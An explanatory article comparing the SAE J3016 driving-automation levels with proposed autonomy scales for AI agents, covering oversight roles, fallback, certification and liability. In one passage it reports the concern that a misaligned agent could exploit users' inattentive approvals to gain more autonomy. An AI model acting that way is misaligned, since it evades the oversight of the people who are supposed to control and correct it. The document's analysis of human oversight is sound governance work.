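# Autonomy levels for AI agents modelled on the SAE J3016 driving levels

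## What is in J3016 that a scale for AI agents could copy?

An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as browsing, running code or sending messages. An agent's autonomy is how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. For example, an agent that drafts a reply and waits for its user to press send has less autonomy than one that answers the whole inbox overnight. Autonomy is separate from capability, which is what an agent is technically able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to stop for permission at every step.

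People want a shared scale mainly because they worry about who can step in. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that agents could make AI's reliability problems worse, because greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes interruptibility and human oversight among its principles for managing agents. To apply such principles to a product, people need to know what its user is supposed to do, and they can't learn that from the word "autonomous" on a product page.

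The car industry had much the same problem and addressed it with J3016, a set of definitions that sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in January 2014 and revised it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in April 2021. Since 2023, researchers, policy institutes and companies have proposed numbered scales for AI agents, some openly modelled on the driving levels. An earlier scale dates from 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone.

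SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current text of J3016, lists four purposes. The first is to clarify the human driver's role, if there is one, while the automation is running. The others are to help lawmakers decide what a rule covers, to give engineers a framework for specifications, and to save time with a shorthand. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, made a more modest case for it in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She called it a convention that "could be other than it is" and pointed out that its critics need its vocabulary to make their arguments.

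### The driving task and its parts

Everything in J3016 rests on a definition of the job. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and SAE International divides it into six subtasks:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
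- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals

J3016 excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the driving task. Those choices count as the user's even when navigation software makes some of them. This exclusion gives the task a clear boundary, so the claim that a system performs all of it has a definite meaning.

J3016 also defines an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Fallback is the response when the automation fails or is about to leave this domain. A person or the system must then either carry on driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop. The committee treats fallback as a separate function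 from driving because a system that can handle an ordinary stretch of motorway may not be able to handle a broken sensor.

Four questions then separate the levels.

| J3016 level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who provides the fallback? | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
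| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A car with automatic emergency braking and conventional cruise control is still at Level 0, because the emergency braking acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, and the cruise control holds a speed without responding to traffic. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed on a sustained basis. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. A Level 2 feature controls both at once, but it can recognise and respond to only some events, and the driver has to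 supervise it and deal with the rest.

From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire dynamic driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over, whom the standard calls the fallback-ready user. That person need not watch the road, but must respond to a request to intervene from the system and to any failure that anyone in the seat would notice, such as a blown tyre. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request to give them time to respond.

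A Level 4 system handles its own fallback, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights, so the person in the driver's seat may be asleep. Some systems can pull over by themselves onto an empty shoulder but need the human on a bridge without one, so they remain at Level 3. Waymo's driverless cars are the familiar example of Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts from them to explain why Level 5 is so hard to reach. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. The system must manage any road and conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, which excludes flooded roads and white-out snowstorms.

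When a human helps a driverless vehicle from a distance, J3016 separates Level 3 from Level 4 by whether the human does part of the driving or only gives advice. This is the part of J3016 closest to the situation of an AI agent that gets stuck. Wendling described a driverless vehicle behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre steers and brakes with a joystick, the vehicle is Level 3. If that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is Level 4.

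### Why the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most

Wendling's committee wanted to draw "a very bright line" between Levels 0–2 and Levels 3–5.

General Motors' Super Cruise is a Level 2 feature. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver's hands can be off the wheel. But Super Cruise does not detect and respond to everything on the road, and it may not warn the driver when something goes wrong. The driver therefore has to be ready to act at any moment, for example if another car cuts in or a load falls off the truck ahead. A camera watches the driver's face, and the feature switches off if the driver isn't paying enough attention.

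Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system. The California Department of Motor Vehicles permitted the company to offer it on designated highways under certain conditions, making Mercedes-Benz the first company authorised to sell or lease cars with a Level 3 system to the public in the state (California DMV, 2023). Mercedes-Benz says drivers can turn their attention from the traffic to certain other activities while Drive Pilot is on, though they must be ready to take over if the car prompts them.

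In both cars a person sits in the driver's seat with their hands free, and a passer-by could not tell the two apart. But the person in the first car is still responsible for driving, while the person in the second has to be ready to take over when needed.

Legal responsibility tends to follow the level, although SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal and the standard itself makes nobody liable. Analysts at S&P Global (2026) write that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2. They list this liability, along with cost and weak demand, among the reasons carmakers are retreating from Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 feature from the revised 7 Series. Mercedes told WardsAuto that the revised S-Class would have a driver-assistance system in the United States instead of an updated Drive Pilot. The company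 markets the replacement as "Level 2++", which is not a J3016 level. Wendling had already said "There are no in-betweens!" when ruling out "Level 2-Plus" in 2021.

The replacement also shows that a system with a higher level is not necessarily more sophisticated. Drive Pilot was restricted to 40 mph and to California and Nevada, while the newer system is designed to handle complex city traffic and change lanes automatically. The newer system has the lower level because a person must supervise it and because it lacks the backup steering, braking and power that Mercedes says a Level 3 version would need.

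### How a feature gets its level

The manufacturer assigns the level. SAE International writes in the explanatory part of the standard that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish or verify one. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what role it has told the user to play. The manufacturer normally bases the level on its own knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing.

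A feature's level does not automatically change when it performs poorly. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 after it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel. Misuse does not change the level or the user's role either. Some Tesla owners defeated Autopilot's attention check by hanging a weight on the steering wheel, and a few left the driver's seat, but Autopilot is still a Level 2 feature and its user is still the driver, wherever they sit.

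Because a J3016 level is not a test score, a false label is harder to expose. But the level tells people in advance what the maker expects of them, which a test score would not do. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, treats a feature's level and its operational design domain together as a promise from the developer to the public. Wendling thought that a company selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability, and that its competitors would probably call it out.

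In J3016, a level applies to a driving feature, and only while that feature is engaged. One car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner can still switch everything off and drive at Level 0. Calling it "a Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise, unless a vehicle has no other way of driving. SAE International regards the division of roles and the operating conditions as two separate axes, which it combined into one set of numbers for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 has to give both its level and its operating conditions.

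J3016 treats its levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers name categories and do not rank quality. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2, and failing to qualify for it does not make a feature unsafe. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The categories are mutually exclusive, and SAE International rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would make it unclear who is supposed to do what.

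The levels are numbered in order of how much of the work the system takes over, so most readers who see a 4 beside a 2 will conclude that the 4 is more advanced. J3016's rule against ranking the levels cannot prevent this.

### The word "autonomous"

A scale for AI agents could avoid the word "autonomous", as J3016 does. J3016 lists it as a deprecated term for driving automation. Researchers in robotics and AI had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but casual use then broadened it to mean little more than "automated". Some people use it only for Level 5 and others for every level, while some American states have defined it to start at roughly Level 3. California, for example, issued an "autonomous vehicle deployment permit" for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system.

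Two of the committee's objections to the word "autonomous" go beyond loose usage. The committee calls a vehicle that depends on outside communication for important functions cooperative rather than autonomous. And in law autonomy means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands. Both objections apply to most AI agents, which rely on outside services and follow instructions. A scale of agent autonomy is still possible, but its authors have to define the word, and a definition based on the user's involvement stays closest to what J3016 classifies.

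### A checklist for agent scales

Six structural elements of J3016 are not specific to driving, so a scale for AI agents could copy them. Each can also be used to test existing scales.

1. A bounded task divided into parts. The scale defines the job and its limits, so that each part can go to the person or to the agent. For a coding agent the job might be repairing a given fault, with the choice of which faults to repair left outside.
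2. A named monitor. Each level identifies who watches the work while it is under way and responds to what happens.
3. A named fallback. Each level identifies who acts when the agent fails or meets something it was not built for. An agent that handles its own fallback needs some equivalent of the stable stop, such as halting without leaving a payment half made.
4. A stated operating domain. The level comes with the conditions in which it holds, which for an agent could be the tools, accounts, data and kinds of request it was designed for.
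5. A level attached to a feature by design intent. The developer declares the level for a particular function, and does not read it off a test score or apply it to everything the product can do.
6. Classification and not ranking. A higher number means that the person has a different role, and carries no verdict on whether the agent is better, safer or more advanced.

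## What are the Knight Institute paper's five levels, and do they come from J3016?

In July 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published a five-level scale for AI agents by three researchers at the University of Washington. Their paper, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". The level therefore depends on what the developers built the agent to do, as it does for a driving feature under J3016. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is closer to something one would have to test.

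Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency and from capability. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it works through calculations all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency, but it is less autonomous if it keeps stopping for feedback. They equate capability with performance on benchmarks, and it can also vary independently of autonomy, since even a weak agent can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task.

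If autonomy is separate from both, developers can choose it, which is the essay's main claim. To illustrate this, the three researchers take a single agent and change only the user's role. The agent can click through programs, browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. In each case, the user asks for the same help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

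### The five roles

| Knight level | User's role | Controls the agent must have | Example systems, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user manages the plan, and invokes the agent or approves its actions | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth (a research prototype) |
| L2 | Collaborator | Control can pass from agent to user and back; both see a shared record of progress | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa and Co-Gym (research systems) |
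| L3 | Consultant | An interface for detailed feedback, beyond simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4 | Approver | Requests for approval before consequential actions; the user can set the conditions | SWE-agent and Devin (coding agents), Manus (a general assistant) |
| L5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | Voyager (plays Minecraft), The AI Scientist (writes research papers) |

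Feng and colleagues assigned levels to the example systems based on public releases and demos, and some of the products have probably changed since. Confusingly, OpenAI's Operator is at Knight L2, while "operator" is the user's role at Knight L1.

At Knight L1 the user does the research and the agent helps. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request, and offers completions when the user starts writing code to chart a dataset. The user handles long-term planning and judgements of preference, such as which data sources to trust. The three researchers recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill.

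At Knight L2 the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. In the example, the user hands over the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and the two work in parallel. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any point, such as when it keeps repeating searches or invents references.

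At Knight L3, the agent does most of the planning and the work. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over or editing its output freely. Suppose the user wants to see the research questions before the agent does any quantitative analysis. At Knight L2 they would delete the analysis step from the plan themselves, whereas at Knight L3 they would tell the agent, which would write a new plan.

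At Knight L4, the agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments on it. Before the agent starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as anything behind a login screen. After that, the agent contacts the user only when it can't get past an obstacle or needs a password, a key to a paid tool, or approval for a consequential action. Before writing the report, it proposes a bullet-pointed document and waits for a yes or no, whereas a Knight L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report. Feng and colleagues worry that users at this level may start approving requests without checking them, and that a misaligned agent could use this inattention to gain more autonomy.

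A Knight L5 agent takes the request and returns a finished report with code and figures. If something blocks it, it keeps trying or works around the problem. The user can only read its activity logs and switch it off. The three researchers think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions, such as a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world, or material so complex that a user's contributions would make the result worse.

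The example shows that one model can support five different products. It is less convincing as proof that autonomy and capability are independent, because knowing when to ask is itself a capability. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how a Knight L4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. If the agent doesn't recognise one, it won't stop for approval, and the user is an observer for that action, whatever the developers intended. Developers can choose fixed controls, such as an approval gate (a point where the agent must stop until a person agrees) before every payment, but they have less control over stops that depend on the agent's judgement.

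### Where the levels come from

The Knight levels are easy to mistake for a version of the driving levels, because both scales run up to 5 and both depend on what the person does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) also cites J3016 as a precedent for graduated scales in the paragraph before it adopts the Knight levels.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* doesn't mention SAE International or J3016 in its text or reference list, either as the Knight Institute published it or in either version of the preprint. Its definition of autonomy builds on one from robotics, which concerns operating for a long period without a human operator. The three researchers credit "existing human-centered views on autonomy" for the idea of organising the levels around a human role, and cite a paper from Google DeepMind.

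Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, proposed levels for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. They hoped their framework would be useful in the way the levels of autonomous driving are, and they cited J3016 as evidence that a standard set of levels makes discussion of policy and progress clearer. The Knight essay cites the 2024 conference version, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract doesn't include the comparison with driving.

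What Morris and colleagues took from J3016 was the practice of having levels, and they applied it mainly to capability. Their main scale runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" according to how an AI system performs against skilled adults. Beside it they set a separate scale of six autonomy levels:

- Level 0, No AI: the human does everything.
- Level 1, AI as a Tool: the human controls the task and automates routine parts of it.
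- Level 2, AI as a Consultant: the AI has a substantial role, but only when a human invokes it.
- Level 3, AI as a Collaborator: human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals.
- Level 4, AI as an Expert: the AI drives the interaction, while the human guides it or performs subtasks.
- Level 5, AI as an Agent: the AI is fully autonomous.

The Google DeepMind scale, by Morris and colleagues, is the most likely model for the Knight levels. It uses names for the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues' Knight levels use names for the user's, so the same word can mean opposite things. A "consultant" in the DeepMind scale is an AI that waits for a human to call on it, but at Knight L3 the consultant is the human, and the agent does most of the work.

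Morris and colleagues name older automation scales, including Sheridan's from 1978, as predecessors of their autonomy scale, but say theirs differs in looking at the style of interaction rather than how much control designers hand to the computer. They use self-driving cars only as an illustration, writing that even when J3016 Level 5 cars are common, people may still want a Level 0 car for driving lessons, for pleasure, for a licence exam or for weather in which the sensors fail. The example supports a point that Feng and colleagues later made central, that greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy levels without obliging anyone to use them. On this point, the two papers are closer than the Knight essay's contrast with earlier frameworks suggests.

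The Knight levels could also have drawn on J3016 indirectly through *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which describes the driving levels in terms of operating domain, driving task and fallback. But the Knight essay cites that paper only for its method of grading agents by inspecting code, which the essay treats as preliminary because code doesn't capture how user and agent interact. By contrast, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) openly acknowledges its debt to the SAE levels, describing all six in a note to the section that contains its own autonomy scale. For the Knight levels, the most one can claim is an indirect link through Morris and colleagues.

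### How much of J3016's structure is there anyway?

A scale can share J3016's structure without being copied from it, so the six-element checklist still applies. The Knight levels match the last element, classification without ranking, most closely. Feng and colleagues write that more autonomy "does not simply mean a better agent", and they give reasons for choosing a low level even when the agent could work at a higher one. They also define autonomy by how the agent is designed, but they assign a level to the whole agent rather than to one of its functions.

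The Knight scale partly covers fallback. When an agent gets stuck at Knight L1 to L4, the user helps, but at Knight L5 the agent must resolve the problem alone. This change resembles the step from J3016 Level 3 to Level 4. However, the scale has no counterpart to a car's stable stop at the side of the road. The only safety control at Knight L5 is the off switch, and Feng and colleagues say that what happens after someone uses it is an open question. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

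No level of the Knight scale makes anyone responsible for monitoring the agent. A Knight L2 user can see all of the agent's work and a Knight L5 user can read the logs, but neither is required to. The scale therefore has no equivalent of J3016's "very bright line" between Levels 2 and 3.

The Knight levels also have no bounded task like J3016's list of driving subtasks. An agent's task is whatever the user asks for. This matters most at Knight L1, where the user is supposed to do the long-term planning and the agent only the short-term planning. Feng and colleagues don't say where one ends and the other begins, so two careful people could disagree about whether an agent that breaks a request into steps is still Knight L1.

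Unlike J3016, the Knight levels include no operating domain and no level 0 for work done without an agent. The missing level 0 matters little because the scale covers only agents. A bigger difference is that the user may be another AI agent, since Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot becomes the user of a specialist medical agent. The specialist could be at Knight L1, the lowest level, with no person overseeing it, so a low level doesn't by itself guarantee human control.

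### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues reintroduce the operating domain when they propose using their levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would be a digital document stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and its operational environment. This is close to permitted autonomy, which is how much an agent is authorised to do on its own in a given deployment.

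Under J3016 the manufacturer assigns the level, but the published *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an outside body certify it. This could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which contains arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a stated setting. The body would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, it would get a certificate that other developers and agents could look up. If not, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

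A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, giving the agent a tool that alters a database creates new situations in which it should ask for approval, and moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard changes what the user and agent can delegate to each other. The developer would then repeat the procedure, with a quicker review for minor changes. Developers often change models, prompts and tools, so a body that applied this rule strictly would have to process many renewals.

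Feng and colleagues see several uses for certificates. One is predicting which agents will work well together. A team made up only of Knight L1 agents would sit waiting for instructions, and one made up only of Knight L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or debug it. Another use is making companies' safety frameworks more precise. Some frameworks treat an AI system's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A Knight L5 agent that does so would trigger the warning. A Knight L4 agent that fails alone but succeeds as soon as a user clicks "approve" would not, even though the risks are about the same.

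### Assisted evaluation

A certificate needs a test behind it. The three researchers sketch one called an assisted evaluation, in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help the agent through a set of tasks. It works like this:

1. The evaluators fix a pass mark and run the agent with no help. If it reaches the mark on all the main tasks, it is at Knight L5.
2. If it falls short, the user gives the help typical of Knight L4, such as approvals and rejections, and keeps a record. If that isn't enough, the user adds the feedback typical of Knight L3, and so on down the scale until the agent passes.
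3. The evaluators read the records and assign the level that matches the help the agent needed.

Suppose the pass mark is 80% and, for simplicity, the tasks count as one test. In this invented example, an agent scores 62% alone, 74% with approvals and 85% with consultation. It first passes in the third round, so it is at Knight L3. An agent at Knight L1 would need five rounds. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect and moving up or down from there.

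The problem is that the level now depends on the agent's success. If the developers had built this agent to run overnight with no user, it would be at Knight L5 by the essay's own definition. But it isn't good enough to pass the first round, so the evaluators would have to bring in a user it was never designed to consult, and they would grade it Knight L3. If the developers then swapped in a better model and the agent scored 81% alone, it would move up to Knight L5, although the user's role in the product hadn't changed. The level also depends on the pass mark. With the original three scores, the agent would be at Knight L5 if the mark were 60% and at Knight L4 if it were 70%.

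So the test partly measures capability, which the essay treats as separate from autonomy. This seems to be because Feng and colleagues describe the target both as the involvement an agent requests and as the minimum involvement it needs to pass. Only the first is mostly a matter of design. J3016 avoids the problem because a feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even when it performs badly.

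This also weakens the test as support for a certificate. The autonomy case has to show that an agent goes no higher than a given level, say Knight L3. An agent that needs consultation to do well might still carry on alone and do the job badly, which a certificate ought to rule out. The result would still help a company decide how closely its staff should supervise an agent, but it would be better to report it as a measure of help needed than as an autonomy level.

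### Who has used the levels?

At least two groups have applied the Knight levels, neither through assisted evaluation. In the larger exercise, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) graded 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They relied on public documents, websites and demos, and ran no experiments. Feng is also the Knight essay's first author, so this isn't an independent trial of the scale.

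| Kind of agent | Number surveyed | Usual Knight levels | Case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 for chat-first assistants | ChatGPT Agent, L2–L4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | Perplexity Comet, L4–L5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1–L2 while someone builds them, L3–L5 once deployed | HubSpot Breeze, L1–L3 while someone builds it, L5 once deployed |

Nearly every entry is a range of levels. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents operate across several levels, and that a single chat product can go from Knight L1 in ordinary conversation to between Knight L3 and L5 for "deep research". They note that users may not realise when a request will trigger real actions. J3016 handles products that span several levels by assigning the level to a feature, and the survey's findings suggest that agents need this at least as much as cars do.

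Users of five of the 30 surveyed agents, including two of the five browser agents, can't easily step in once the work has started. Six of the business platforms run deployed agents that respond to events, such as an incoming email, with no human involved in the task. Four agents, including HubSpot Breeze, have no documented way to stop them. This is hard to reconcile with Breeze's grade, because an off switch is the one control that the Knight scale requires at L5. Breeze may have an undocumented one, but on the public record it has the autonomy of Knight L5 without the required off switch.

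The boundary between Knight L2 and L3 proved hard to apply consistently, even for a team that included one of the scale's authors. An agent needed at least intermediate autonomy to enter the survey. Staufer and colleagues take that term from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who use it for a system that performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. They equate this with Knight L2, but the Knight table describes L2 as joint planning and execution and says the agent "plans and executes most tasks" at L3.

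The TrustX framework, which the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026 to help organisations sort their own agents by risk, also uses the Knight levels. Whoever fills in the assessment picks the level. Liu and colleagues map Knight L1 and L2 to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium and L5 to high, which turns a classification of roles into a ranking by risk. In practice the level has little influence on the result, because the framework also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 is enough to make it high-risk. In Liu and colleagues' examples, a decision-support tool at Knight L1 or L2 is rated high-risk because it may handle regulated data, while a purchasing agent at Knight L3 is rated medium. Knight L5 alone makes an agent high-risk, but fully autonomous operation already scores a 3 on one of the twelve dimensions.

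A level number should be given with its scheme's name, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. They count a self-driving car like Waymo's as a physical agent, and they put physical agents at Knight L5 in the riskiest case, when a human can only monitor them. In J3016, Waymo's cars are at Level 4 because they drive only under certain conditions, a limit the Knight levels don't record.

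## How do the scales that openly borrow from J3016 grade an agent?

Unlike the Knight levels, at least four scales for AI agents openly cite driving automation as a model, and each changes a different part of J3016 to suit its purpose. A policy brief uses its levels to work out who should pay for harm, and two researchers use theirs to decide how much oversight an agent needs. The head of a security industry group wants companies to match their controls to an agent's autonomy. An IBM engineer wants to guide organisations that hand their IT operations to agents.

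### Who pays when an agent does harm?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) is a policy brief by Soder, Smakman, Dunlop and Sussman, published by the European think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It concerns tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm even if they have no contract with whoever caused it. In a negligence case, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant didn't take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. That is difficult when an agent chooses its own route to a goal, because the fault might lie with the user for writing vague instructions or with the developer for building an agent that couldn't cope with them.

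Interface's answer is that liability should follow control. It sorts agents into five levels using three criteria:

- scope: whether the agent handles narrow, predefined tasks or broad, open-ended goals
- control: whether the user or the agent decides when to act and how to complete the task
- access: whether the agent works in a closed system, on a limited set of sites or on the open web

The levels draw more on Morris and colleagues and on a table from the AI company Hugging Face than on J3016. The brief takes its liability argument from driving. J3016 states operating conditions alongside the level, whereas Interface makes access part of the level, so giving an agent access to the whole web can raise its level even if the user's role stays the same.

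The brief is inconsistent about the level at which liability starts to shift from users to developers. According to its summary, liability rests largely with the user at Interface Levels 1 and 2 and begins to shift towards developers at Levels 3 and 4. According to the main text, it stays with the user up to Level 3 and shifts at Levels 4 and 5. If an Interface Level 3 agent orders the wrong goods, the user can't tell from the brief whether the developer should share the cost.

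Interface also considers strict liability, under which someone can be liable even after taking every reasonable precaution. It thinks this might suit Level 5 agents, as well as Level 4 agents whose built-in checks don't reduce the risk enough. It hopes a higher standard for Level 5 would push developers towards Level 3 or 4 agents with explicit controls, such as user approval for payments.

Interface acknowledges the brief's limits. A Level 5 user has little control, so a rule of "less control, less liability" would largely protect them and might encourage them to deploy agents carelessly. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing and deploying an agent with care. It also points out that British law requires self-driving cars to have official authorisation, while no such regime exists for agents, and that researchers haven't settled how to measure an agent's autonomy.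 It leaves open what an agent's equivalents of steering, accelerating and braking would be, whereas J3016 specifies the driving tasks before it defines the levels.

### Does British law use levels?

The part of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that sets up authorisation has a single self-driving test and no numbered levels. Interface says that both this law and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 classify vehicles by levels of autonomy, which is misleading for the 2024 law. To pass the test, a vehicle must have been designed or adapted so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

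The Secretary of State judges the vehicle against stated locations and circumstances. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) gives the example of a car that passes only for motorways in daylight. The authorisation then names each self-driving feature and gives it one of two modes. A "user-in-charge" feature drives for part of a journey and needs a person who can take over. A "no-user-in-charge" feature can drive the whole way, and a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems.

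The self-driving test is close to J3016's dividing line between Levels 2 and 3, because it depends on whether a person has to watch the road. Interface links the Act to J3016 Levels 3 to 5, which is roughly right. But the two modes don't match J3016 Levels 3 and 4. A motorway feature that can always stop safely by itself could be J3016 Level 4 and still need a user-in-charge for the rest of the journey. The Department for Transport explains that this person must stay awake, whereas J3016 allows the occupant of a Level 4 car to sleep.

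The main text of Interface's brief also wrongly says that the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes users liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, and it uses this to justify leaving liability with the users of Level 1 to 3 agents. Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, subject to some exceptions. This immunity ends if the car properly asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The person also remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. Elsewhere the brief describes the immunity correctly.

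According to the Scottish Law Commission, the 2018 Act requires the insurer in a civil claim to compensate the victim directly, without proof that anyone was at fault. Interface would like a similar rule for agents, with insurers then recovering the money from whoever was responsible.

Unlike J3016, the 2024 Act takes into account what the vehicle can do as well as what its makers intended. The Secretary of State can therefore suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or stops passing the test. There is little experience of how well this works. In September 2026, Carrilho wrote on the website Net Zero Compare that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

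The Act is a better model for agent liability than Interface's account of it. A comparable law for agents would ask whether the user may stop watching a particular feature under particular conditions and, if so, would name a company that answers for the feature. Such a law wouldn't need five levels, and courts can also take autonomy into account without them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, thinks a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Its statement isn't binding, but it makes the system's autonomy and the supervision it should have had relevant to the outcome, as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports.

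*Acting with AI* (2026) classifies interactions instead of assigning levels to agents. It applies the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings when someone uses an agent purely as a tool, and the test of control that courts use for independent contractors when person and agent plan together. "Autonomous drift" is a separate category. Because the category depends on what happened, one agent could fall under different rules in different incidents, which a fixed level wouldn't allow.

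### Tasks and oversight

The closest adaptation of the driving levels is in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent by the range of tasks it can do and by how much it needs its principal, the person or system directing it:

- A.0, no autonomy: the agent can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it can do one automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
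- A.2, partial: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time.
- A.3, intermediate: it can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, with the principal overseeing it when those circumstances don't hold.
- A.5, full: it can do all tasks without oversight or control.

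A.2 is nearly a copy of J3016 Level 2, but A.3 differs from Level 3. A J3016 Level 3 car does the whole driving task within its domain, so the person can stop watching the road. An A.3 agent does only most of the work, and the scale doesn't specify whether anyone has to watch it while it works. An A.4 agent that leaves its operating conditions goes back under the principal's oversight, whereas a J3016 Level 4 car has to reach safety alone.

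The scale also doesn't define "all tasks", which affects the grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at A.3. It chooses and plays its moves without human oversight, but people start and end the games, handle technical problems and make sure that it follows tournament rules. If the task were playing a game of Go, AlphaGo would do all of it within a narrow domain, which sounds like A.4. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's car an A.4, even though passengers decide where it goes and the company monitors it remotely. J3016 avoids this ambiguity by defining the driving task.

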